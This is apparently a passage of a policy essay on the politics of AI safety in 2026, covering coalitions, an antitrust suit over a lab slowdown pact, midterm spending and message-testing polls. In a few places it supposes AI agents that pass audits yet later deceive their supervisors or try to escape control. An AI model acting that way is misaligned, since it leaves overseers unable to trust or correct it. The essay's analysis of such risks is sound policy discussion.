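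It is weaker evidence of support for measures against misalignment. The tests in the proposal would check whether an AI program follows regulations and best practices, protects private data, resists hackers and treats groups fairly. An agent could pass all of them and still deceive its supervisors later. Disclosure is a little more relevant to misalignment, because one argument for it, which convinced 78%, was that testers see only a program's outputs and can't look at every possible one.

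The Maryland figure for testing is also far above YouGov's 42% for independent audits before release. The question format probably explains much of the gap, though the countries may also differ. The Maryland participants read about each proposal and then accepted or rejected it separately. The British respondents considered several measures at once, and those who had already supported stricter government regulation might have felt no need for private auditors as well.

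### Where the two diagnoses lead to different policies

People who worry more about AI's controllers and people who worry more about misaligned AI can agree on many policies. Both want outsiders to see what companies are doing. They start to disagree when a policy changes who holds power over AI.

| Policy | If controllers are the main danger | If misalignment is the main danger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
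| Independent audits | Expose false claims and secret loyalties | Find deceptive behaviour before release | Agree |
| Safety standards | Stop companies from cutting corners for profit | Make rivals test as thoroughly as each other | Agree |
| Incident reporting | Stops companies from hiding their failures | Lets researchers study near misses | Agree |
| Whistleblower protection | Helps staff expose abuses of power | Helps staff report warning signs that managers ignore | Agree |
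| Licensing that favours large firms | Protects the companies that are already too powerful | Leaves fewer developers to supervise | Conflict |
| Open weights | Spread power, but also help criminals | Make a dangerous model impossible to recall | Conflict |
| Single state project | Gives a few officials enormous power | Could end the race within a country | Conflict |
| Joint slowdown by companies | Lets rivals agree to compete less | Gives researchers more time | Conflict |

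People who worry about AI's controllers also disagree about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Those who fear monopolies have reason to want more of these models, while those worried about terrorists have reason to want fewer.

The agreement in the top half of the table is also less complete than it looks. Auditors have limited time, so checking whether a hiring program is biased leaves them less time to check whether an agent will try to escape. Two groups that both campaigned for an audit law could still disagree about what auditors should look for once it passed.

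### The lawsuit over the AI slowdown

The conflict over joint slowdowns reached an American court in September 2026. Amodei published his essay calling for one on 12 September, and Altman, Musk (whose AI company is SpaceXAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies on behalf of subscribers nationwide, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

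The suit relies on the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements between competitors to restrain trade. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. They argue that the main rivals harm consumers by agreeing to progress more slowly than they would under competition, because subscribers get less for their money.

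The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow its own work for safety's sake, but they object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, combined a fear of misalignment with blame for controllers when he said that AI "will quickly spin out of human control and could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies determine how safe it is.

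The liability argument also depends on individual accountability, and competition causes the same problem here. If each company would prefer that everyone slowed down but would lose customers by slowing down alone, each will keep racing, even if all of them think the race is dangerous. The July statement by AI employees described roughly this situation. The plaintiffs cite it as early evidence of the alleged conspiracy, while someone worried about misalignment would see it as a reason to let the companies make an agreement.

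Amodei had expected legal trouble, and in his essay he asked the government to mediate between the companies or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work on safety.

Officials were suspicious of the companies' motives. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety rules and permission to agree on limits. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the exemption they sought as broad, although Amodei had asked for a narrow one. "Moat-digging" means trying to keep competitors out. Critics of the industry reached a similar view, and Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to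 Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

The companies may not need an antitrust exemption. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives them several ways to work together on safety, with different degrees of protection and oversight. The question was still under debate in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether the law should treat an agreed slowdown as ordinary safety cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection.

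An agreement between the companies to share test results, or to delay one dangerous kind of training until outsiders have examined it, would be easy to defend as a safety measure. If it also delayed cheaper subscriptions or ordinary improvements, it would look much more like a cartel. Outsiders can tell the difference only if they know the terms, so secrecy should worry people on both sides.

Opinion polls don't settle the dispute. In the Quinnipiac survey, 77% wanted American AI companies to slow down or stop, but the pollsters didn't ask whether rivals should arrange this among themselves. Independent standards would be easier to reconcile with the plaintiffs' case, because they would bind every company and no company would have written them in private.

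The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, or even an antitrust exemption. Altman said he would welcome a federal framework with consistent safety requirements. A slowdown that the government set and supervised might therefore satisfy both sides, but President Trump had already rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

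## Which groups can work together on AI safety, and where they divide

With President Trump opposed to new regulation, supporters of an AI safety law need allies in both parties. A coalition could include teachers, Catholic priests, people who fear human extinction and people who mainly dislike billionaires. These groups might back the same law for different reasons, and they could easily disagree once someone has to write the details.

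### Shared rules and shared beliefs

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out that people can agree on a rule without agreeing on why it is right. He called this an incompletely theorized agreement. For example, people may all want to protect endangered species, though one thinks humans have a duty to nature, another worries about ecosystems and a third hopes for new medicines. If they had to agree on their reasons first, they might never act. AI audits could attract support in the same way. A union official might want audits to expose software that sacks people unfairly, while an alignment researcher wants them to catch a model that deceives its testers.

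Sunstein's idea explains how such an alliance can form. Paul Sabatier, an American political scientist, focused more on how long alliances last. His advocacy coalition framework, developed with Hank Jenkins-Smith, sorts beliefs into three layers. Deep core beliefs are basic values, such as how much liberty matters compared with equality, and they rarely change. Policy core beliefs concern one area of policy, including how serious a problem is, what causes it and who should have authority over it. These change slowly, often after a shock such as a disaster or a change of government. People revise secondary beliefs, such as whether fines work better than licences, much more readily. Sabatier expected allies and opponents to stay roughly the same for a decade or so when a dispute involves policy core beliefs.

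Groups with different policy core beliefs should be able to win a single fight together, especially if they only have to block a proposal. Writing a long law together is harder, because many of its details depend on what the law is for. An alliance should last longer if its members agree on the cause of the danger and on who should have the power to stop it, even if they disagree about the size of fines.

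### What each group wants

Campaigners who focus on misalignment think very capable AI would be dangerous no matter who owned it. The AI Policy Institute says in *New Polling* that its purpose is to teach policymakers and the public about the need for oversight of "the catastrophic risks posed by superintelligence". In its early 2026 poll of eight states with competitive Senate races, 81% of likely voters preferred regulatory guardrails and 6% preferred no regulation. "Guardrails" is vague enough to cover almost any group's demands, which helps explain why so many voters chose that option.

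Labour unions approach AI first as a workplace issue. In October 2025 the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, published "workers first" principles on AI, calling for stronger collective bargaining, limits on harmful uses at work, better training and a say for workers in how companies develop the technology. An employer could meet all of these demands while using an AI system that nobody knows how to align.

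Consumer groups worry about several harms. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn’t Buying It* lists job insecurity, corporate power, weak oversight and risks to children, and argues that the industry's promises are not enough. Anti-monopoly campaigners focus more on corporate power and on enforcing existing law. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has argued that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

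Child-safety groups have narrower aims, so they can bargain with AI companies more easily. Common Sense Media, which advises parents on media and technology, concluded in 2025 that nobody under 18 should use AI companions, chatbots that act as friends or partners. In January 2026 it joined OpenAI, until then its opponent, in proposing a California ballot measure on children's use of AI. An alliance with OpenAI makes more sense for a group that wants safer chatbots than for one that wants OpenAI to stop building more powerful models.

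Religious bodies tend to discuss AI in terms of human dignity. *Antiqua et nova*, a Vatican document on AI from January 2025, states that moral responsibility stays with the people who make and use a system, and expresses concern that only a few companies hold power over AI. This position is close to blaming the people who control AI, although the document also discusses existential risk.

Populists on the left and right both distrust the people who own AI. In *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, Janssen (2026) treats Sanders, a socialist senator, and Bannon, President Trump's former strategist, as "strange bedfellows" in the backlash against AI. Sanders wants a moratorium on data centres and protection for workers. Bannon objects more to a technological elite remaking society without asking anyone.

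*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) distinguishes these populists from safety campaigners, though trackers of campaign money often label both "pro-safety". Gage summarizes the left-leaning populists' view as "the problem is who controls AI, not the technology". Safety campaigners would say the technology is a problem too. This is a disagreement over policy core beliefs, which Sabatier thought people rarely give up.

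The AI industry is also divided. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with candidates), wants light regulation and one national law. Its donors think heavier rules would entrench big companies and help China. Anthropic has put $40 million into a rival network, Public First, which wants binding rules for the most advanced developers.

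People who think safety warnings serve the big companies have different aims. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, makes this argument to defend startups. Some critics on the left make much the same argument because they want the government to be tougher on Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The Superintelligence Statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a statement of about 30 words calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Steve Bannon, the former Obama adviser Susan Rice, Prince Harry, the retired admiral Mike Mullen and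 Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advised Pope Francis on AI, also signed.

The statement closely fits Sunstein's idea. Its short preamble gave reasons ranging from economic obsolescence and loss of liberty to national security and extinction, and Bannon and Rice could both sign without agreeing on any of them.

The statement also left out almost every issue that would start an argument, including how to measure superintelligence or public buy-in, which government would enforce the ban, and what to do if China ignored it. Signing it required very little sacrifice from anyone who did not run an AI company, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign when it appeared. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

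The public broadly agreed with the signatories. Public Citizen cites a poll by the Future of Life Institute that month in which 64% of American adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until someone had proved it safe, and 5% wanted development to go as fast as possible. These figures warrant some caution because the institute was campaigning for roughly this result, but later polls by others also found that most Americans favoured a slower pace.

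The statement is good evidence that people with opposite politics will sign the same demand, but much weaker evidence that they could agree on a bill.

### The fight over state laws

The coalition against federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject, has also won twice in Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Child-safety groups, unions, Republican governors, state attorneys general from both parties and Bannon all objected, and in July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried to attach pre-emption to a military spending bill that autumn and failed again.

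Parents' groups wanted to protect state rules on chatbots, musicians in Tennessee the state's law against cloned voices, and safety campaigners California's rules for advanced models. The groups didn't have to approve of each other's laws to agree that Congress shouldn't cancel their own.

Public Citizen cites a November 2025 YouGov poll in which 57% of Americans opposed the attempt to use the military bill to ban state AI regulation, and 19% supported it. Trump voters opposed it by 43% to 25%, with about a third expressing no view. Some people may have objected to the tactic, since people often dislike Congress adding unrelated measures to a bill. But in a different poll in May 2025, before the attempt, nearly three in five likely voters opposed a ban on state AI regulation, including half of Republicans.

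An opponent can try to break up such an alliance by giving one member what it wants. When President Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws in December 2025, he also asked for a proposal to Congress that would leave state child-safety laws alone. If Congress had accepted the proposal, parents' groups would have had less reason to defend the state AI laws that other members wanted.

Safety campaigners might accept a different bargain, in which strong federal rules replace state ones. They have good reason to prefer a national law, because a model trained in California can do harm in Ohio. Pre-emption is mostly a question of which policy instrument to use for them, but for state legislators and groups that win mostly in state capitals, it is a question of who should have authority, which is part of the policy core.

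Anthropic ran into this problem in October 2026. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that the company circulated a safety bill that included federal pre-emption, which it had broadly opposed, and that one of its senior policy officials later walked back parts of the bill. Anthropic says it opposes pre-emption unless rigorous federal rules are in place. That position is consistent, but people who didn't trust the company could easily see the draft as a trick. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, makes a similar complaint about OpenAI, which he thinks ultimately wants to stop states from regulating AI.

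### The November midterms

In the October AP-NORC poll, a month before the congressional elections, 8 in 10 adults called it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). If both figures are close to 80%, at least about 60% gave both answers (80 + 80 − 100). Most Democrats and most Republicans agreed on both aims, which is encouraging for an alliance between unions and safety campaigners. Few adults thought either party had an advantage in handling AI.

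The parties disagreed about other priorities. Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats cared more about environmental harm. About three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

Democrats then won control of both houses of Congress. The law firm WilmerHale's advice to companies, *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), describes AI as a newly prominent issue, with candidates from both parties campaigning on job losses, children's safety and electricity bills that people blamed on data centres. The firm expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda in January. Candidates mostly talked about harms that voters could see at home, and the firm's list of campaign issues doesn't include loss of control.

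It is less clear whether AI decided the election. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* in the AI newsletter Transformer, argues that AI did not decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly credits the Democrats' wins to their use of voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But voters can call several things a major factor, and many would have voted the same way anyway. In Jain's poll five months earlier, only 6% put AI among their top two issues.

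Voters were clearer about data centres, going against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also connects anger over data centres to Democratic victories. A family angry about its electricity bill and a campaigner afraid of superintelligence can both vote against a data centre, but the family might well change its mind if the company pays for the power.

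AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million on the elections by Gage's count. Groups labelled pro-safety spent $44.4 million of that, more than the $27.9 million spent by the pro-industry side. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker that puts the total at $79 million.

| Network | Main funders | What it wants | General-election record |
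|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife | Light regulation and one national law | Lost three competitive races, won safe seats and one Florida district |
| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | Binding rules for advanced developers | Its Democrats won, most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | To make AI companies' money a liability for politicians | Every candidate they opposed lost |

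The populists' perfect record does not prove that voters punish politicians close to AI companies. Their 11 targets were ten people, because both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, and nine of the ten were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the effect of the party's bad year.

Party alone accounts for almost all the results. Gage names 24 candidates whom these networks, or a conservative pro-AI group called Alliance for a Better Future, backed or opposed in the general election. Guessing that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right for 22 of them. The exceptions were Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican who was supported by Public First and won, and Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat who was opposed by Guardrails Alliance and lost.

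A Democratic primary is a better test, because both main candidates belong to the same party. In June, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores in New York's 12th congressional district, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry network did not defeat the policy by defeating Bores. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes Bores as saying the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

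Afterwards the networks became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes AI super PACs changing tactics as they faced a backlash from both parties. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of that investigation. Wins in safe seats are weak evidence of what voters think of AI.

The pro-safety camp is also divided over money. Guardrails Alliance, a populist group, told reporters that it aimed "to make AI money politically toxic", but Public First, nominally its ally, depends heavily on money from Anthropic. If Guardrails Alliance succeeds, politicians will have reason to refuse help from both networks.

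Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, takes the election as a mandate. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that voters backed guardrails and that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. Hashim expects a strong bill within months, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and up to 261 in the House. With those numbers, they would need only four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. If the president vetoed the bill, however, a two-thirds majority in each house would require

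67 − 56 = 11 Republican senators

290 − 261 = 29 Republican representatives

A Democratic coalition could pass a bill with a little Republican support, but it would need the populist right or the president to make it law.

### The laboratory leaders as messengers

Some of the most prominent people calling for such a law run the companies it would regulate. About three-quarters of Americans have little or no trust in them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September 2026 and published a second plan on 30 November. It proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested letting the government block training or releases.

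VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that other leaders spoke out within hours. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for shared limits on superintelligence, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control. VandeHei and Allen think people should perhaps believe these leaders, because most businesses have always fought limits on competition.

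Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry bends regulation to serve itself. His argument is about fixed costs, which don't grow with a company's size. If audits and evaluators cost $30 million a year, a company with $30 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a startup with $15 million couldn't afford them at all. The large company would then have fewer rivals, whether or not the rules made anyone safer.

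Exempting small companies would weaken this objection, and California's 2025 law reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Sacks replies that exemptions based on computing power can protect fewer companies over time. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his complaint that Anthropic's October draft covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that costs $40 million today would cost $10 million in four years, so a fixed threshold would cover smaller and smaller firms. This is a good reason to update the threshold or add a revenue test, but a weak reason to exempt the largest companies.

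In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Karpf (2026) also accuses Amodei of favouring his own company but draws the opposite conclusion. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere. But when Amodei wrote his September essay, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and it already followed the rules he wanted. Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent, because many who sit beside engineers earning five times as much will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron before Enron collapsed. He wants the government to impose the rules and punish companies that break them.

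Amodei's November plan partly addresses this criticism. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote. It is still unclear who would pay the evaluators.

The evidence about motives is mixed. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, which probably cost it money. But Brockman signed OpenAI's appeal for shared limits in the same year that he was one of the largest donors to Leading the Future, which campaigns for light regulation. He could want one national law that is strict about superintelligence and lenient about everything else, but a suspicious voter is unlikely to see his actions that way. Sacks has interests too, since he is a venture capitalist.

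A law can be worth passing even if some of its supporters stand to profit from it. The economist Bruce Yandle observed that Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers because the laws removed their competition. The bootleggers' profits had no bearing on whether the Baptists were right about alcohol. Likewise, Anthropic might gain from an AI testing law that also makes a disaster less likely. Legislators can consider whether the law would be worth having if Anthropic had never asked for it.

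In politics, though, people can reject a message because they distrust whoever delivers it. Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, told Curi that it was hard to imagine a group "more out of touch with everyday Americans" than the AI industry. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, said, "You cannot trust billionaires to make decisions to keep us safe." Administration officials were also annoyed that Amodei had attended a White House meeting on AI safety in late September without mentioning incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. Anthropic says it briefed officials after completing its reviews.

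Sabatier and his colleagues used the term "devil shift" for the tendency of people in long policy disputes to see their opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they are. Someone in this frame of mind suspects a company's motives whether it opposes regulation or requests it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation draws accusations of hype and regulatory capture. Anthropic's endorsement could therefore lose a bill some of the populist votes it needs. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, written for the conservative magazine National Review, Terry (2026) says Amodei's proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

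Amodei agrees with the public that the people who control AI matter. He writes that AI's risks, including the risk of losing control, "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". Populists would accept that claim but disagree with him about whether he should be one of the people making those choices.

### Where the allies could split

Anti-monopoly campaigners and startups would oppose safety campaigners over open-weight models. National security conservatives may side with the safety campaigners because many of the best open models are Chinese. WilmerHale expects Congress to look closely at American companies that host Chinese models.

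**State power.** A law that lets officials block a training run would give that power to the Trump administration until January 2029. WilmerHale expects Democrats to investigate AI companies' financial ties to the administration, including donations towards a new White House ballroom. Democrats who suspect that companies are buying favours might not want the administration's officials to decide which models are safe. Many conservatives would have the same worry about the next Democratic president.

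Liability might appeal to both, because it gives the decision to courts. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks prefers product liability to a system of official approval, and Hashim thinks the new Congress could consider strict liability for developers. They may well disagree about how strict it should be. Sacks also says in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that the fear of AI "is becoming a panic".

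**Competition with China.** Safety campaigners and China hawks can both support restricting exports of advanced chips. The hawks want to keep America ahead, and the campaigners want to limit how many countries can build dangerous systems. They would probably disagree about a treaty. Amodei wants to keep the export controls while negotiating with China on safety, but a hawk may see any agreed slowdown as giving up the lead. Public Citizen cites a 2024 poll in which 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful approach over a race to build extremely powerful AI. The careful option was described as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so a hawk could choose it without wanting to slow down.

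In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect the winning party to split into more than two camps, and one party insider told them there is no plan. Progressives want moratoria and taxes that fund worker protection. Business-friendly Democrats prefer milder measures, such as agreements that make data centres pay their neighbours. Others would start with popular disclosure rules, or support the safety lobby's demands for audits and limits on chip exports.

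AI companies could exploit this last division. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic proposed capital accounts, wage insurance and a larger safety net alongside mandatory testing. A union whose members would receive some of the profits might reasonably drop its demand for a slowdown if the money was enough and the jobs didn't disappear too quickly. The same offer would do nothing for someone who thinks the next model might escape human control, so safety campaigners could lose their largest ally if unions accepted it.

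## How safety policy is described to the public and what message tests show

Campaigners who agree on an AI testing law must still decide which danger to mention first in a leaflet and whether to accuse anyone. These are choices about framing, which means describing an issue so that some considerations stand out more than others.

Equivalence framing puts the same fact in different words. "The model refused 95% of dangerous requests" and "the model obeyed 5% of dangerous requests" describe the same test result, but the second sounds worse. Emphasis framing draws attention to different considerations, all of which may be true. For example, the Center for Humane Technology's *AI and the 2026 U.S. Midterms*, a guide for candidates, cites public support for safety testing on national security grounds and, separately, because of AI's risks to children and families.

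If equivalence framing changes people's minds, they have reacted to the wording alone. People can reasonably change their minds after emphasis framing, because the message may mention a danger they hadn't considered. Most disputes about how to present AI safety are about emphasis.

### One testing law in three versions

Suppose a bill would require an independent body to test powerful AI systems before companies release them. A campaigner who blames reckless companies could write in a leaflet: "AI companies are racing to beat their rivals, and the rest of us suffer for their mistakes. Make them pass an independent test first." The culprits here are executives who cut corners, and the obvious remedies are inspections, fines and liability. A reader convinced by the leaflet might see no need to test a system built by a careful charity or by the government.

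"Terrorists want AI that will help them build weapons. Let independent experts find out what a system would do for them before it goes on sale." This message supports the same bill but blames people outside the company. It suggests filters that refuse dangerous requests, identity checks on customers and better protection against theft. A developer could address these concerns by not releasing its model to the public, but a misaligned system can do harm even when only its developer is using it.

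A campaigner worried about misalignment could write: "Nobody yet knows how to make the most powerful AI reliably do what people intend. Independent experts should check that we can control a system before anyone releases it." In this message, the AI is the source of the threat, and a company deserves blame only if it releases a system without evidence that it can be controlled. The remedy is to test systems for deception and escape attempts, and to stop any that fail.

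This last version can undermine the bill. If nobody can control such systems, some readers may wonder why passing a test would make one safe, and may prefer a ban. After the summer's break-ins, they may also want testing to start long before release. Other readers will take "control" to mean that ordinary people have no say over AI companies.

Campaigners don't always use the message that matches their main worry. The AI Policy Institute exists to warn about superintelligence, but when it published its January 2026 polling, it quoted Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network saying that powerful AI "cannot fall into the wrong hands".

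### Concern, support and action

A message can make people more worried, make them support a policy, or make them do something, such as vote, donate or write to a politician. Success at one doesn't guarantee the others. In the July Harvard CAPS / Harris poll (2026), 82% of American voters said AI had social dangers, two-thirds wanted the country to slow down its development, and 53% said they would be more likely to support a candidate who favoured a slowdown. Even the last figure is only voters' prediction of their own behaviour, and in Jain's poll a month earlier, few voters had put AI among their top issues.

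Real action is rare, which makes it expensive to study. Suppose 3% of the people who read one leaflet email their representative, compared with 4% of those who read another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 95% level of confidence, a researcher would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 5,300

people in each group. Researchers usually settle for asking people how they feel or what they would do.

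### Extinction compared with jobs and children

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that campaigners should start with harms closer to people's daily lives. It suggests that extinction messages fail because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The paper acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence of these effects for AI. Two of its four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk.

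An October 2025 study tested 18 messages on 1,063 American adults. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, each of which showed four messages and asked which would make them most and least likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by those about children. Those about existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second-last in most demographic groups.

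This method, called MaxDiff, is good at ranking messages but can't show whether any of them works. The simplest MaxDiff score for a message is

(times chosen as most likely − times chosen as least likely) ÷ times shown

Each question produces one winning and one losing message, so some messages must score below zero even if all 18 would lead people to protest. Existential risk motivated people less than jobs did, but it may still have motivated them.

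The test also used only three messages per theme. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the mental health theme's score, which would otherwise have been about zero. A similarly bad message could have lowered the existential risk theme's score, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme generally mattered more than its style.

The ranking is believable, but the conclusion about mobilisation is less well supported. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected them to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The top-ranked theme might therefore produce little action. The lack of a mass movement after extinction warnings doesn't show that other warnings would create one, since people had also been hearing about AI and jobs for years. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s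 Affordability Crisis* (2026) found that in January 2026 AI still ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance to American voters, although it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year.

Navigator Research also found that people worried most about harms close to their daily lives. In its July 2026 survey of competitive congressional districts, the messages that raised the most concern were about harm to children and health and about rising prices. (*Perceptions of Costs in the Congressional Battleground* (2026), its May survey of 67 such districts, was based on text-message interviews with 1,500 people.) The July survey measured concern, not support for a law or willingness to act. It also provides little evidence about whom people blame, because a child could be harmed by a negligent company, a predator or a chatbot that ignores its instructions.

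Trippenbach and colleagues didn't test a theme about reckless companies. The closest theme was probably inequality, which did worse than jobs and children. Their test therefore supports talking about concrete harms, but doesn't particularly support blaming the people in charge.

### Stating the danger directly

Some campaigners still warn about loss of control. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes an event in Berkeley where people who normally made videos about romance novels or climate change got advice on explaining rogue AI.

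Some evidence suggests that direct warnings can persuade people who are willing to listen. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares co-wrote the book, gave the talk and runs a research institute that warns about superintelligence. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

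The median exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven wide ranges and the middle person moved up by one. The average rose by only about six percentage points, and 61% didn't change their answer. Newcomers moved more. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Without a control group, it is hard to separate persuasion from the social pressure of answering the same question twice in an hour. Attendance was also voluntary, so the sample may have left out people who dislike thinking about death. The survey measured concern and whether people agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. The share who agreed rose from 93% to 96%.

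In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, people read a three-minute article about superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% said they had become at least moderately more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% said they had become at least moderately more supportive of federal regulation. These figures are probably too high because people were judging how much their own views had changed. They still suggest that the danger of misalignment can lead people to support a policy as well as frighten them.

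### Messages that name a culprit

The closest test of messages that blame companies against messages about loss of control comes from Britain. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) reports a survey that YouGov carried out in late 2025 with a weighted sample of 2,774 adults. The Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropic body, funded it. Respondents heard five recorded messages in random order and moved a slider between 0 and 100 as they listened. They then rated how persuasive each message was.

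| Message | Who is at fault | Proposed remedy | Final rating out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | American technology firms led by billionaires | Consent and payment for creators | 75.4 |
| Independent regulator | Large companies that add risky AI to essential services | A body that can test, audit and switch off systems | 72.7 |
| Workers | Global corporations that replace British workers | A say for workers and unions | 72.2 |
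| Long-term risk | Nobody in particular | Unspecified safeguards | 70.4 |
| Innovation and growth | Nobody | Clear rules with less red tape | 67.1 |

Stone concludes that messages work best when they name an actor, a concrete harm and a remedy. The ratings fit this, but five messages are too few to show which of these matters. The message about long-term risk differs from the one about a regulator in its culprit, harm, timing and remedy, and their ratings differ by only 2.3 points. People may simply prefer "test, audit and switch off" to "build safeguards". The long-term message also mentions terrorism and bioweapons, so it mixes misuse with misalignment.

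Stone relies partly on the slider, which stayed low during the long-term message, and takes this as a sign that the argument failed to engage people. But when the slider fell during the workers' message, Stone says people were reacting to the corporations' plans rather than rejecting the message. People hearing a message about losing control of AI could likewise be reacting to that prospect. Among the most anxious group, whom Stone calls "Alarmed Populists", the long-term message rose from 54 on the slider to a final rating of 77, just behind the regulator message at 79.

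A separate question asked respondents to choose between reining in the unchecked power of billionaires and supporting business to drive growth. They chose reining in billionaires by 63.5% to 27.1%, and even supporters of the right-wing party Reform UK did so by 55% to 34%. This is good evidence that a message about billionaires' power can appeal across party lines, but the question did not compare it with a warning about misalignment.

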